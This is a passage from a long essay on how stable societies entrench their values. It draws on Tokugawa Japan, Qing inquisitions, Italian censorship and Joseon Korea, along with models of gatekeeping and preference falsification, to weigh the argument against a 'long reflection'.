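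Sadanobu addressed the edict to Hayashi Nobutaka, the rector of the Hayashi family's academy, though its name suggests a ban on dissent throughout Japan. He ordered Hayashi to teach the shogun's retainers only Cheng-Zhu learning and appointed two supervisors to make sure he did. Greenlee adds that the edict also covered other schools that taught those retainers, and that the shogunate was to choose its officials from Cheng-Zhu scholars.

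Ibi (2023), in *The Kansei Prohibition of Heterodox Studies and Reform of the Education System*, sees the edict mainly as a remedy for a failing school. Confucians from western Japan, led by Shibano Ritsuzan, had been calling for a ban on heterodox teaching, and Sadanobu had brought Shibano to Edo in 1788. But Ibi thinks Sadanobu's real aim was to clear out corruption at the academy and bring in new talent. Hayashi Nobutaka, the head of the family that ran the school, fell ill under the pressure and died in 1792, aged twenty-six, without an heir. The following year Sadanobu's government chose Hayashi Jussai, a daimyo's son of the same age, to succeed him. In 1798 the shogunate took direct control of the academy.

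Sadanobu justified the edict by falsely claiming that the shogun's family had trusted in Zhu Xi's learning since Ieyasu's day and that the academy had strayed from it. Greenlee compares two books to show how much accounts of Ieyasu's rule had changed. In 1614, while Ieyasu was alive, Miura Jōshin described the regime in terms of the three teachings of Buddhism, Shinto and Chinese thought. A samurai writing in 1816 described Ieyasu as a ruler who built his state on a Confucian classic and kept his Buddhism out of politics.

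Around the time of the edict, somebody also forged a code of a hundred laws in Ieyasu's name. Some historians think the forger was a Buddhist. The code mentions offices and customs that began only under Ieyasu's grandson, which shows that it is a forgery. One article plainly defends entrenchment: "Incorrect customs that have lasted for fifty years should not be changed." Scholars were still printing the code as genuine in the late nineteenth century.

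The edict influenced schools far beyond the academy. Paramore cites a count of domain schools in which 118 followed Sorai's teaching and 5 followed the Hayashi academy between 1716 and 1788. The numbers were 56 and 55 between 1789 and 1829, and 13 and 160 between 1830 and 1867. Japanese Confucianism therefore became less varied in the last decades of the regime, after a century and a half of remarkable openness. Zhu Xi's victory seems to owe much more to official favour than to argument, since his followers had been arguing with Sorai's for decades before the shogunate chose between them.

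### Stagnation or reform?

For much of the twentieth century, historians took the edict as evidence that Confucian orthodoxy meant stagnation. Maruyama's early work, written during the Second World War, drew on Hegel and Max Weber, who had portrayed Chinese thought as static. He treated the later defenders of Zhu Xi as supporters of a frozen society. A 1974 English translation introduced American scholars to this view, and Robert Backus largely followed it in three articles on the edict. Paramore notes that Maruyama's own later work was much more nuanced.

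Paramore argues that these historians misread the purpose of the orthodoxy. Its advocates began as independent teachers in Osaka in the 1770s, men from the provinces with little hereditary standing. They disliked Sorai's school because they thought it had degenerated into literary games, and they wanted a common education useful in government. Koga Seiri, who became one of the academy's professors, wrote in 1789 that no single person, however talented, could know enough to govern, and that a ruler needed several ways to hear how people lived. Although the state was built on inherited rank, Koga also wanted to cut "superfluous officers", who drew stipends for doing nothing, and to create posts only where there was work to do.

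The academy was also less narrow than the edict suggests. Shibano praised seven earlier Japanese scholars by name, four of whom did not belong to Zhu Xi's school. Students had to support their arguments with textual evidence. Koga's grandson, a professor at the academy, learned Dutch and became the first director of the government's institute for the study of Western books.

This convincingly describes what the reformers wanted, but Paramore's further claim that they opened government to people from below needs more qualification. Only men who already met the hereditary requirements could use the examinations to win office. In the five examinations between 1794 and 1806, 36 heads of the shogun's direct retainer families earned one of the top two grades. Between 73 and 100 per cent of each group had a post within ten years, but the first post depended on where their fathers had served. One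 of the best candidates, Ōta Nanpo, later rose well above his father's level. Shibano wanted the ruler to know about the common people's suffering, which is very different from letting them criticise him in public.

Sadanobu made public criticism harder. In the year of the edict he required publishers to get new books approved, and the shogunate then kept the popular writer Santō Kyōden in handcuffs for fifty days over three satirical books. Two writers on the Russian threat were treated very differently, and it seems to have mattered a good deal that one addressed the rulers and the other the public. In 1778 Koga had urged the shogunate, in a secret memorial, to adopt Western cannon and ships. Hayashi Shihei, no relation of the Hayashi rectors, printed a book on coastal defence for general readers, and in 1792 the authorities destroyed his printing blocks and confined him to his brother's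 house.

Openness to information did not make the reformers' advice more humane. Koga's memorial also proposed granting Ainu lands to Japanese lords and using the Ainu as soldiers, on the model of Qing China's expansion.

### Dutch learning and the arrests of 1839

In 1771 a group of doctors watched a dissection at an Edo execution ground with a Dutch anatomy book in hand. The body matched the Dutch drawings, not the Chinese ones they had always trusted. Sugita Genpaku and his friends spent about three years translating the book, although they knew hardly any Dutch at first, and published it in 1774. Scholars of "Dutch learning" went on to study astronomy, chemistry and gunnery, and in 1811 the shogunate set up its own translation office.

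They got into trouble when they applied what they knew to policy. In 1837 coastal guns fired on an American merchant ship, the *Morrison*, which was returning shipwrecked Japanese sailors. Watanabe Kazan, a painter and domain official, and Takano Chōei, a doctor, wrote against the standing order to drive foreign ships away. Kazan never published his essay, but officials found a draft when they searched his house in 1839. They sent him home under house arrest, and he killed himself in 1841. Chōei received a life sentence, escaped during a prison fire and died in 1850 when the police found him. The official behind the arrests, Torii Yōzō, was a son of Hayashi Jussai.

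In 1842, after hearing that Britain had defeated China, the shogunate told coastal officials to stop firing on foreign ships and supply them with fuel and water. It did not change its mind about the policy's critics. Scholars had been willing to test their beliefs against new evidence, and the government used the results when it felt threatened, but it wanted to decide who could draw political conclusions from them.

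### Loyalty to the dead and kindness to dogs

Some moral rules changed a great deal during the long peace. In the early seventeenth century, samurai admired retainers who killed themselves when their lord died, and several of the shogun's highest officials did so in 1651. In 1663 the shogunate condemned the practice as wrong and useless. When a retainer of the Okudaira family ignored the ban in 1668, the shogunate moved the family to another domain and cut its income. The custom soon almost disappeared. Hereditary rulers had an obvious interest in keeping retainers alive to serve the next heir, and few samurai seem to have regretted the change for long. The change was an improvement by most standards, but it came about by government order rather than through debate.

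Between 1682 and 1705, the shogun Tsunayoshi (ruled 1680–1709) issued more than a hundred orders, known together as the laws of compassion for living things. They required people in Edo to register their dogs, forbade owners to abandon sick horses and restricted fishing for sport. The orders repeatedly told people to act from a compassionate heart. When asked whether homeless children merited a ruler's attention, Tsunayoshi replied, "why should a truly benevolent man ask whether a matter is great or small?" He also wanted villages to register mothers and young children to prevent infanticide.

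Tsunayoshi thought that if the law trained people to be kind to animals, they would become kinder to one another. Greenlee traces the idea to an older tradition that equated Buddhist compassion for all living things with Confucian benevolence. By Tsunayoshi's time, many Confucians rejected that view. Hayashi Razan, the first of the Hayashi scholars, had argued that benevolence mainly concerned human beings, and that killing rats could be benevolent if it removed an evil.

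People remembered the laws for their penalties. In 1702 a dog killed a duck belonging to one of the shogun's veterinarians, and the veterinarian crucified the dog on his neighbour's fence. The court ordered him to kill himself. Later writers claimed that the laws had led to the death, exile or imprisonment of hundreds of people. The historian Beatrice Bodart-Bailey finds little evidence of enforcement on that scale, and thinks the laws were a rational response to problems such as packs of stray dogs in a fast-growing city.

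Tsunayoshi's successor repealed most of the laws when he took office in 1709, though rules against abandoning children survived. The critics had a good argument, since a government that executes people in the name of kindness has misunderstood kindness. But they dropped the concern for animals along with the punishments. If animals matter, a stable society reached a moral insight that depended almost entirely on one man and lost it within thirty years, much as one would expect from Gwern's account of moral change.

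### Infanticide in eastern Japan

The campaign against infanticide lasted longer and achieved more. Parents called the practice *mabiki*, the farmers' word for thinning seedlings. The historian Fabian Drixler's *Mabiki* (2013) shows that in parts of eastern Japan in the eighteenth century, couples commonly raised only two or three children. They thought it responsible, not cruel, to keep only as many children as they could bring up properly, and many people did not regard a newborn as fully human yet.

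As their villages shrank, domain governments began paying families to raise more children, monitoring pregnancies and commissioning preachers. Posters gave mothers who killed their babies the face or shadow of a demon. According to Drixler, opponents of infanticide redefined humanity to include newborns and exclude parents who refused to raise them. Village registers show more and more couples raising all their children in the nineteenth century. Others continued to kill some of their newborns, and Drixler finds traces of hundreds of thousands of infanticides in the modern state's statistics. By 1925 women in the region had nearly six children on average, in places where people had once thought four extravagant.

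These registers did not record babies who died soon after birth, so the number of infanticides can only be estimated. The change in attitudes is still the best evidence from Japan that ordinary people could revise a deeply held value while the old regime was in power. A couple could stop killing newborns on its own without spoiling its children's marriages, unlike a Chinese family that wanted to give up footbinding. But the lords had a strong financial motive, because empty villages paid no tax, and they offered money along with their sermons. Nobody can say how much the arguments would have achieved without the money.

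### The outcast groups

Life got worse for people at the bottom of society. The largest outcast group, whom others called *eta* ("great filth"), dealt with dead cattle, made leather and helped carry out executions. Another group, the *hinin* ("non-people"), included beggars and street performers. Both groups inherited their status, although some *hinin* could regain an ordinary one. The work was indispensable, and some of it took skill. At the dissection of 1771, a ninety-year-old outcast cut up the body and pointed out the organs to the doctors.

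Restrictions on outcasts grew tighter in the eighteenth century. In 1778 the shogunate ordered officials to crack down on those who passed as farmers or townspeople. Several domains made outcasts wear distinctive clothes or badges. In 1856 more than a thousand outcasts in the Okayama domain marched in protest against an order to wear only plain clothes dyed brown or blue. The domain did not enforce the order, but it imprisoned the leaders, and several of them died in jail.

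The treatment of these people meets Kitcher's test for a moral problem, since they resented it and said so. Few scholars took up their cause, and Confucians who disagreed about almost everything else rarely asked why a tanner's child should be untouchable. One exception was Katō Hiroyuki, who had taught at the shogunate's institute for Western books. In 1869, the year after the regime fell, he proposed ending outcast status, and the new government did so in 1871. Many farmers were furious, and in 1873 rioters in the Mimasaka region killed eighteen former outcasts. Discrimination against descendants of the outcasts has continued into the present century.

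### How well Japan fits the argument

The first premise, that scholars had centuries of relative security, holds better for Japan than for China or the Latin Church. Famine and fire killed many people, but no army threatened the schools for over two hundred years. Scholars' freedom varied, though a teacher out of favour in one of the hundreds of domains could often find a patron in another, much as masters could leave medieval Paris. The shogunate could still intervene in any domain, and criticising its policies was dangerous in both the 1660s and 1839.

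The second premise, that central values stayed largely the same, holds. However, Greenlee observes that while the substance of Tokugawa law stayed remarkably consistent, lawmakers kept changing the reasons they gave for it. Ieyasu's advisers appealed to the three teachings, Tsunayoshi to compassion and Sadanobu to Zhu Xi, but throughout these changes birth still decided a person's place and subjects still owed their lords obedience. None of the four outcomes in the inheritance example quite describes a rule that is kept while the argument for it is replaced several times. The rule may have been sound and had many good arguments for it, but it is more likely that something other than the arguments kept it in place.

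Practices changed more than the laws on rank did. Samurai stopped killing themselves when their lords died, and many villagers stopped killing their babies, but the position of outcasts worsened and animals were protected only briefly. Ordinary people's hopes also changed. Earlier protesters had mostly begged their lords to be benevolent, but after a minor samurai killed the son of the unpopular chief minister in 1784, townspeople began to worship the killer as a god who would renew the world.

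American warships forced the shogunate to open its ports in the 1850s, and samurai from the south-western domains overthrew it in the emperor's name in 1868. They used ideas that Japanese scholars had developed over the previous century by studying ancient poems and chronicles. Long study had produced an alternative to the regime, but it took a foreign threat to put it into practice. Within eight years the new leaders had abolished the domains, the legal status groups and the samurai's stipends. They kept the ban on Christianity at first, and exiled more than three thousand villagers from near Nagasaki whose communities had secretly kept the faith for over two centuries. The government took down the public notices against Christianity in 1873, after Western governments had protested.

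## How an orthodoxy keeps itself in place

Chinese emperors, medieval popes and Japanese shoguns defended very different doctrines by much the same means. They chose officials and teachers partly for their views and punished some of the people who disagreed, which gave others a reason to hide what they thought. Scholars built their careers on explaining texts they had no power to discard. These practices can protect a true doctrine as easily as a false one, so they count as entrenchment even where the doctrine is right.

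### Gatekeeping

Gatekeeping means selecting people for office, teaching posts or publication partly by whether they hold approved views. After the Japanese shogunate began choosing its officials from Cheng-Zhu scholars, many domain schools adopted the same teaching.

Yasheng Huang, who described the Chinese examinations as pure memorisation, thinks they mattered more than the doctrine they tested. In a 2023 interview with The China Project, titled *The Rise and Fall of the EAST*, he defines China's past by this practice of shaping people's minds rather than by Confucian values, and he attributes the country's autocracy and stability to it. If he is right, examiners could have used the same method to keep many other doctrines in place. The Taiping rebels, who set examinations on Christian texts, seem to have reasoned the same way.

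An example with invented numbers shows how quickly gatekeeping can work. Suppose 20 per cent of a kingdom's scholars think brothers should inherit equally, while the rest think the eldest son should inherit everything. Dissenters pass the examination a quarter as often as orthodox candidates. Out of 1,000 candidates, 320 of the 800 orthodox and 20 of the 200 dissenters pass, so dissenters hold 20 of the 340 posts, or 5.9 per cent. If these people teach the next generation, which takes over their mix of views and faces the same examiners, the dissenters' share falls to 1.5 per cent, and then to 0.4 per cent a generation later. Dissent has almost vanished within a century without anyone having to refute it.

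That version leaves out persuasion. Suppose that in each generation 5 per cent of the orthodox scholars who pass become convinced that the dissenters are right.

| Generation | Gate, nobody changes sides | Gate, 5% of the orthodox change sides | No gate, 5% of the orthodox change sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 5.9% | 10.6% | 24% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 7.7% | 27.8% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 6.9% | 31.4% |
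| 20 | practically 0% | 6.7% | 71.3% |

Twenty generations is five or six hundred years, about as long as the Chinese examination orthodoxy lasted. Without examiners to remove them, dissenters persuade most scholars in that time. When examiners do remove them, dissenters reach only about 7 per cent of scholars, even though their arguments are just as persuasive. Their share reaches that level within three generations and then stays there, because each generation produces as many new dissenters as the examiners remove.

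The dissenters' share settles at the fraction of the orthodox they persuade each generation, divided by the fraction by which the examiners cut their chances of passing. Here that is 5 per cent divided by 75 per cent, or about 7 per cent. If dissenters passed nine-tenths as often as the orthodox, their share would still settle at only half. To take over completely with the 75 per cent cut, they would have to persuade three-quarters of the orthodox in every generation.

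The arithmetic is the same whether or not the dissenters are right. They might be cranks, and the examiners might be keeping them out of the courts much as medical schools keep out people who think they can cure cancer with prayer. The calculation also assumes that no dissenter returns to orthodoxy. If 5 per cent did so in each generation, the dissenters' share without the examiners' screening would settle at half.

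Real selection systems also filter imperfectly. Most candidates in China's civil service examinations failed, and many of them went on to teach and write, so those who passed were not the only ones shaping the next generation. An examiner can also mark only what a candidate writes, so someone who privately rejects the approved answer but can reproduce it will pass as easily as a believer.

### Punishment and the people who escape it

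The clearest example of punishment is the burning of Jan Hus. But in all three eras only a small fraction of scholars suffered anything like this. Punishment probably had a larger effect on people who saw what happened to others, though this is hard to detect because nobody can count the books that frightened authors did not write. Nobody knows, for example, what the bishop of Paris prevented with his condemnation of 1277. Economists have tried to measure such effects for two later campaigns.

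Xue and Koyama (2019), in *Autocratic Rule and Social Capital*, studied 86 cases from the Qing dynasty's literary inquisitions between 1661 and 1788, in which the state prosecuted people for speech or writing it considered subversive. The emperor made the final decision in each case, and it was hard to predict what would offend him. One man was punished for a line of verse asking why the clear wind, which cannot read, kept turning the pages of his book. The character for "clear" is also the name of the dynasty. Another man who had used similar imagery escaped because the emperor changed his mind at the last moment, noting that such phrases were common in poetry. The emperor had Liu Zhengyu, who held the lowest degree, executed because his proposal for reducing peasant unrest included a suggestion about how officials should dress.

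Wang Xihou was a 64-year-old dictionary maker. His provincial governor found nothing wrong with his work, but the Qianlong emperor read it himself and decided that it showed too little respect for a dictionary his own grandfather had commissioned. The emperor executed Wang and his sons and enslaved 21 other members of the family. The governor nearly lost his life for missing the offence. Officials therefore had good reason to report too much, and neighbours who said nothing about a suspicious text could be punished too.

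Xue and Koyama studied how such a case affected the prefecture (a district between county and province) where it happened. Inquisitions mostly took place in rich and learned prefectures, so simply comparing affected prefectures with the rest would mislead. They therefore compared affected and unaffected prefectures that had similar populations, terrain, roads and numbers of earlier examination graduates, decade by decade from 1700 to 1830. If the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, a gap that opens after a case is the effect of that case.

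They counted the people who became well known enough to be listed in a modern biographical dictionary. The number who were between 15 and 30 when the case occurred fell by 36 per cent. Among older people the fall was smaller and statistically uncertain, as one would expect if they had already made their names. They also counted local charities, such as orphanages and soup kitchens, which they treat as a sign that people were willing to cooperate with others outside their own clan. After its first case, a prefecture had about one charity fewer than it otherwise would have had, a gap equal to 38 per cent of the average. The gap grew for four decades and then persisted. The victims were far too few for their absence to have caused this.

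The estimated effect on charities is about twice its standard error, which only just meets the usual test of statistical significance. It is also weak evidence about doctrine, because most of the victims were suspected of despising the Manchus, not of disagreeing with Zhu Xi, and a man could stop organising charity without changing his views on widows. The study is better evidence that arbitrary punishment makes people withdraw from public life, including the public argument that a reflecting society would depend on. Xue and Koyama also find that people in the affected prefectures today report less trust in strangers, but that finding calls for more caution because it connects events more than two centuries apart.

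Fear may also have affected who entered the examinations. In their working paper *The Literary Inquisition*, Koyama and Xue (2015) found that after a case, fewer men from the victim's home prefecture became officials through the examinations, by about a quarter of a standard deviation per decade. They have since superseded that paper, so the figure is provisional. They speculated that honest people stayed away and left government to those willing to accommodate themselves to the system. If so, punishment made the pool of candidates more compliant without any change in how examiners marked.

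### Censorship in Italy

Blasutto and de la Croix (2023), in *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, tried to separate the harm that censors do to books from the harm they do to careers. They gathered data on nearly 3,000 published members of Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750, and counted each member's publications, including later editions, in today's library catalogues. They also checked whose books the Church had put on its Index of Prohibited Books, which the papacy first issued in 1559. Readers who kept a forbidden book risked excommunication and the loss of their property. Even a theologian who belonged to the body that ran the Index had several of his own works on it.

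The typical Italian scholar active between 1470 and 1539 has 93 publications in the catalogues, compared with 27 for one active between 1680 and 1749. Across Europe as a whole, the figure only fell from 53 to 51. In the early period, censored authors had published far more than the rest, but the difference shrank over time. This may be because talented people moved into safer subjects, as Michelangelo Ricci did when he gave up mathematics, at which he was competent, and became an authority on Church law in Rome. It may instead be because the Church changed its policy. The data on authors alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

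To estimate the effect, Blasutto and de la Croix built a model in which each generation learns from the books of the one before and then writes its own. Books are either compliant or "revolutionary", meaning that the Church considers them heretical, and printers choose which kind to print. The more revolutionary books there are, the more likely it is that the best idea a young author meets comes from one of them, so whichever side is ahead extends its lead. If 52 per cent of authors are revolutionary, the odds are 52 to 48, or 1.08 to 1. The next generation's odds are the square of that, 1.17 to 1, or 54 per cent. A society that starts above half ends up entirely revolutionary, and one that starts below half ends up entirely compliant.

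Censorship raises this tipping point to 1/(2 − β), where β is the fraction of revolutionary books that censors remove. Blasutto and de la Croix estimate that the Church removed 18 per cent, which raises the tipping point from 50 to about 55 per cent. They also estimate that about 52 per cent of Italian authors were revolutionary around 1500, so censorship put Italy below the tipping point. In their simulation, the revolutionary share falls to 29 per cent by 1680–1749 with censorship and rises to 62 per cent without it. Fairly weak censorship could reverse the trend because the two sides were so nearly balanced.

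They conclude that without censorship the average scholar's output, measured as the logarithm of the number of publications, would have been 43 per cent higher by 1680–1749, with a range of 27 to 59 per cent when they vary their assumptions. This is a several-fold difference in the number of publications. About half of the effect comes from people choosing compliant work and half from the missing books. Italy's economic decline had roughly a quarter of the effect of censorship. As a check, they ran the model for Great Britain with a lower starting point and no censorship, and the result was fairly close to what British scholars published.

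These numbers depend heavily on the model, because nobody observed how many authors were revolutionary. Blasutto and de la Croix infer it from the share whom the Church censored, which was never above 11 per cent, and they assume that censorship struck revolutionary authors at random. A count of publications is also a poor measure of truth and an even worse one of moral insight. But the study gives a plausible size for an effect that the invented kingdom leaves out. A gate also affects candidates who never apply, because people with unwelcome ideas and other talents can anticipate it and do something else.

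### Hidden disagreement

Someone who disagrees with an orthodoxy may also stay where they are and pretend to agree. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification. According to Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, he defines a person's private preference as what they would express without social pressure, and their public preference as what they convey to others. Falsification means choosing a public preference that differs from the private one. The secret Christians near Nagasaki did this for generations.

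In *Chameleon voters and public choice*, Kuran (1987) modelled a society that decides by open voting. People weigh what they privately want, the pressure from others and the satisfaction of being honest. When they gain more from conforming than from being honest, they conform, which adds to the pressure on everyone else. A policy that few people privately favour can therefore have strong public support. A secret ballot would expose this, but Kuran points out that the society may not adopt one.

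Silence can be stable even where everyone disagrees with the orthodoxy. For example, nine scholars might all privately think that widows should be free to remarry, but be willing to say so only after others have. The first would speak once one other person had, the second once two others had, and so on up to the ninth, who would wait for nine. Nobody goes first, so to an outsider all nine seem to support chaste widowhood. If a tenth scholar arrives who will speak whatever the consequences, the first of the nine joins her, then the second, until all ten have spoken, even though the nine have not changed their opinions. Living Economics' *Private Truths and Public Lies* uses such thresholds, which it takes from Kuran, to explain why Arab regimes fell so suddenly in 2011 after one man's act of desperation.

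Duffy and Lafky (2021) tested the idea in a laboratory, where participants weighed the reward for conforming against the reward for expressing their real preference. Even after most of the group had privately come to hold what was once a minority opinion, public support for the old one could continue because members of the new majority did not know they were a majority. How soon the group switched depended on how much more conformity paid than honesty did. Wang Xihou risked far more than these participants, and greater risks from honesty should make silence last longer.

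According to Mackie, footbinding was a different problem, because families could know that their neighbours disliked the custom and still be unable to stop alone. A scholar who hides his views has the more basic problem of not knowing that others agree with him. Publishing honest opinions anonymously might help him, but it would have done little for families who still had to find husbands for their daughters.

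Over time, a society can come to believe what its members once only pretended to believe. Living Economics describes Kuran's view that ideas people avoid because they are dangerous to voice may eventually stop occurring to anyone. Children hear only what adults say in public, so a private doubt is lost when the doubter dies unless he has passed it on. Japan's hidden Christians could pass on their beliefs within whole villages, but Andō Shōeki had only a small circle of pupils, and his attack on hierarchy fell into obscurity. In the invented kingdom, this loss of dissenting ideas would lower the rate of persuasion, because fewer orthodox scholars would encounter the dissenters' arguments. If that rate fell from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the dissenters' share would settle at a little over 1 per cent instead of 7 per cent.

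Preference falsification, in which people publicly profess views they don't hold, complicates any argument from the historical cases. The learned class of an era may have been less convinced of its values than its books suggest, so the stability may partly have been in what people said rather than what they believed. But hidden opinions leave few records, and a historian who assumes secret doubters behind every orthodox text can explain away any amount of agreement, including agreement that scholars reached honestly.

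### Commentary on a fixed canon

The last mechanism is professional incentive, which works without threats. Where scholars agree on which texts have authority, they make their reputations by solving problems within those texts. A commentator who reconciles two passages of the *Analects* adds to what his colleagues know, while one who argues that the *Analects* is wrong about fathers and sons makes their learning, and his own, less valuable. So clever people work on refining the doctrine, and each generation leaves the next with more commentary to master before it can say anything new. Chinese examination candidates, for instance, kept memorising chapters of the *Book of Documents* after Yan Ruoqu had shown they were forged.

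Fear can strengthen this habit. Xue and Koyama note that no subject was certain to be safe under the Qing inquisitions, so writers did best to write nothing or to keep to technical questions about language. Fear does not explain all of China's textual scholarship, since much of it began as an attempt to understand why the Ming had fallen. But it gave scholars who had considered writing about government another reason to date manuscripts instead.

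Commentary is also the easiest of the four mechanisms to escape, because refinements sometimes add up to a revision, as they did with the medieval ban on usury. People can still reach new conclusions under a fixed canon, but they have to present them as old ones. Itō Jinsai and Dai Zhen, for example, both attacked Zhu Xi in the name of the ancient sages. This is harder where the canon is explicit, so Confucius's remarks on humaneness gave a reformer much more room for reinterpretation than his remarks on obeying one's father.

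### What happens without war, growth or commerce

A long reflection would presumably have no emperor or Index of Forbidden Books, and its designers could remove many of the barriers to dissent. Larks argues that bad ideas could spread in it anyway. In his account, ideas compete for believers but have usually also faced some outside test. A tribe with foolish beliefs about hunting went hungry. Wars selected against societies that turned inwards, and in peacetime customers leave firms that misunderstand what they want. These pressures favour accurate beliefs. Most of them would weaken or disappear in a world without war or space settlement and with limits on population.

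Deliberate choice, which is the purpose of the reflection, would remain, along with everything else that makes an idea spread. People may adopt a belief because it is fun to hold, makes them look good, or helps them claim resources for fellow believers or shame those who disagree. Larks fears that without outside tests these advantages would matter more than truth.

Larks's example is the modern university, where he thinks what he calls "woke" ideas became more entrenched than in business. He regards these ideas as largely indifferent to truth. A firm, he argues, loses money when it hires for opinions instead of productivity, whereas academics depend for jobs, publication and promotion on peers who face few consequences for being biased. Larks gives no measurements to support the contrast, and peer judgement is also how mathematicians catch false proofs. His description does fit the gatekeeping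 example, however, because the arithmetic there is the same whether a king appoints the examiners or the scholars elect them.

He adds that a society without growth would be close to zero-sum, so that one person could gain only at another's expense. People would then put their effort into politics, where moral arguments help in winning a larger share. But someone who argues for that purpose starts from the conclusion that they deserve more.

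MacAskill would discourage lying, bullshitting and brainwashing during the reflection, especially by people in power. Larks replies that this would miss subtler failures, such as researchers rerunning an analysis until it gives the answer they expected, or avoiding a thought because it might lose them friends. He also doesn't think migration would reliably show which societies are better. A pleasant society that has no children could look superior because it keeps attracting young people raised elsewhere. And if international rules limited the size of countries, as MacAskill suggests they might, people could not move freely to where they preferred.

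Larks considers the obvious objection that war and commerce test whether people understand the physical world, while the long reflection is about values. Success in war or commerce cannot show that a society's values are right, because facts about how things are do not by themselves settle how they ought to be. A society could in principle make great moral progress while its technology stood still.

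His first reply is that some moral truths are closely connected to facts. People learn the value of autonomy partly by seeing what happens when others are free to choose. He admits that only those with certain views about the nature of morality can give this reply. The reply also covers only some facts. The Genoese and Venetian merchants who bought people at Black Sea ports passed every commercial test that Larks describes, and they learned a good deal about what their customers wanted. War is an even stranger way to learn moral truths. Among the rival states of ancient China, it favoured Qin, which had Legalist advisers and heavy punishments.

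He prefers the reply that practical work trains habits of mind. Engineers have to follow a chain of reasoning and accept unwelcome results, and a society that depends on them gives these habits status, so its philosophers acquire them too. This is more plausible because it requires only that competition improve thinking in general, not that it reward good values. But people do not always apply these habits to moral questions. The Japanese doctors who changed their minds about anatomy at the dissection of 1771 had an outcast cut up the body for them, and outcast status lasted another hundred years.

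Much also depends on how much a society would keep growing and changing while it reflects. Larks criticizes a version in which growth more or less stops, though he grants that MacAskill does not clearly ask for this. Ord expects ordinary life and most kinds of progress to carry on. If they did, firms could still fail and engineers would still have bridges to build, so society would lose the tests that come from war and expansion but keep those that come from commerce. Larks himself proposes reflecting while growing and settling other galaxies. That would keep all the tests, but it would also mean taking the irreversible steps that the reflection was meant to delay.

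Lukas Gloor, a writer on ethics who commented on Larks's essay, doubts that anyone can predict the effect of removing competition. People who no longer need to signal their intelligence or loyalty might think more carefully, but they might also drift towards values that could never motivate anyone in ordinary life. He also notes that people often commit to a moral cause out of desperation at the state of the world. Fewer would have that reason in a period that begins only once the worst dangers are over, and he does not claim to know whether people's values would then be better or worse.

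## Whether stability caused the entrenchment

Gatekeeping, punishment, silence and commentary explain how an orthodoxy survives once it is established, but not why people established it or whether a long calm makes people more likely to establish one. The third premise of the argument from history is that stability itself led China, the Latin Church and Japan to keep their inherited values. To defend it, a critic of the long reflection has to show that calm made the difference, which is hard because of how critics chose these three eras.

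### Three eras chosen for their result

Suppose a doctor wants to know whether living in a quiet village helps people live longer. She visits three quiet villages known for their centenarians and finds many old people in each. She would have found them whatever effect quiet has on lifespan, because she chose the villages for their old people. Her mistake is called selecting on the outcome, which means choosing cases because they show the result one wants to explain.

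Critics of the long reflection think of imperial China, the Latin Church and Tokugawa Japan because these societies are famous for their orthodoxies. They are therefore not a fair sample of stable societies, and treating them as one can badly mislead. Suppose a stable society has an 80 per cent chance of keeping its central values for centuries if stability entrenches values, and a 50 per cent chance if stability makes no difference. Someone who starts out undecided and treats the three eras as a fair sample will compare 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.512, with 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125, and end up about 80 per cent confident that stability entrenches values.

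But if critics would only ever have named eras that kept their values, all three were certain to have kept them on either hypothesis. The probability of the evidence is then 1 on both hypotheses, so confidence should stay at 50 per cent. The three histories can still refute the claim that time and calm are always enough, and they show in detail how particular scholars won or lost arguments, but they cannot show how often stable societies entrench their values.

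A better method is to pick eras for their security alone and only then look at what happened to their values. Suppose three out of four such eras kept their values. If stability entrenches values, so that each era has a 0.8 chance of keeping them, the probability of this result is 4 × 0.8³ × 0.2, or about 0.41. If it does not, and each era's chance is 0.5, the probability is 4 × 0.5⁴, or 0.25. Confidence that stability entrenches values would rise modestly, from 50 to 62 per cent.

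These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured either chance. Assuming a stronger effect does not help the critic. If stable societies kept their values nine times in ten, the same result would raise confidence only to 54 per cent, because the one era that changed would be stronger evidence against the hypothesis.

The calculation also treats each era as separate evidence. But Japan's Confucianism came from China, partly through Korea, and Korea's came from China too. If two of the three eras that kept their values were following the same borrowed teaching, it may be fairer to count them as one. That leaves two out of three eras keeping their values, which gives a confidence of 51 per cent.

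The 50 per cent figure is also a guess at how often societies would keep their central values if stability had no effect. Societies at war may keep theirs as often as stable ones do. Slavery, for example, outlasted every war of the ancient Mediterranean. If most societies keep most of their values for centuries whatever happens to them, we should expect calm ones to do so too.

### Eras chosen for their security

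Tokugawa Japan would qualify for a list of stable eras because of its long peace. Other candidates are Joseon Korea, the Roman Principate and the rich democracies since 1945.

The Joseon dynasty ruled Korea from 1392 to 1910. The country had about two centuries of relative peace before the Japanese invasions of the 1590s and the Manchu invasions of 1627 and 1636, and more than two afterwards. The dynasty's founders relied on followers of Cheng-Zhu learning, who used the new state to remake Korean life. They took land from Buddhist monasteries, and a law code of 1485 barred the sons of remarried widows from the civil examinations. They also campaigned against customs under which a husband often lived with his wife's family and daughters inherited equally with sons. Martina Deuchler shows in *The Confucian Transformation of Korea* (1992) that this campaign took until the seventeenth century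 to succeed.

Korea's first long peace was therefore a time of great change, though an authority had chosen the direction in advance. The orthodoxy became strictest after the invasions. When the Manchus conquered China, many Korean scholars concluded that Korea was the last home of true Confucian civilisation, and some treated any departure from Zhu Xi as treachery. The leading scholar Song Siyŏl denounced Yun Hyu, who had written his own commentaries on texts that Zhu Xi had explained. In 1680, after Yun's political faction lost power, the king ordered him to drink poison. Song was ordered to do the same in 1689, after his own faction fell. Yun's death was probably due more to factional politics than to his commentaries. Even so, the orthodoxy hardened after a period of danger and humiliation, which is some evidence against the view that calm causes entrenchment.

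Korea also had many hereditary slaves, around 30 per cent of its people at the peak by common estimates. Yu Hyŏngwŏn (1622–1673), a scholar from the slaveholding elite, argued that it was wrong for children to inherit slavery and that hired workers should gradually replace slaves. King Yeongjo had Yu's book printed in 1770. From 1731 the child of a slave father and a free mother was born free, and in 1801 the government freed about 66,000 slaves owned by its own offices. In 1894 a reform council abolished slavery, along with the civil examinations and the ban on widows remarrying.

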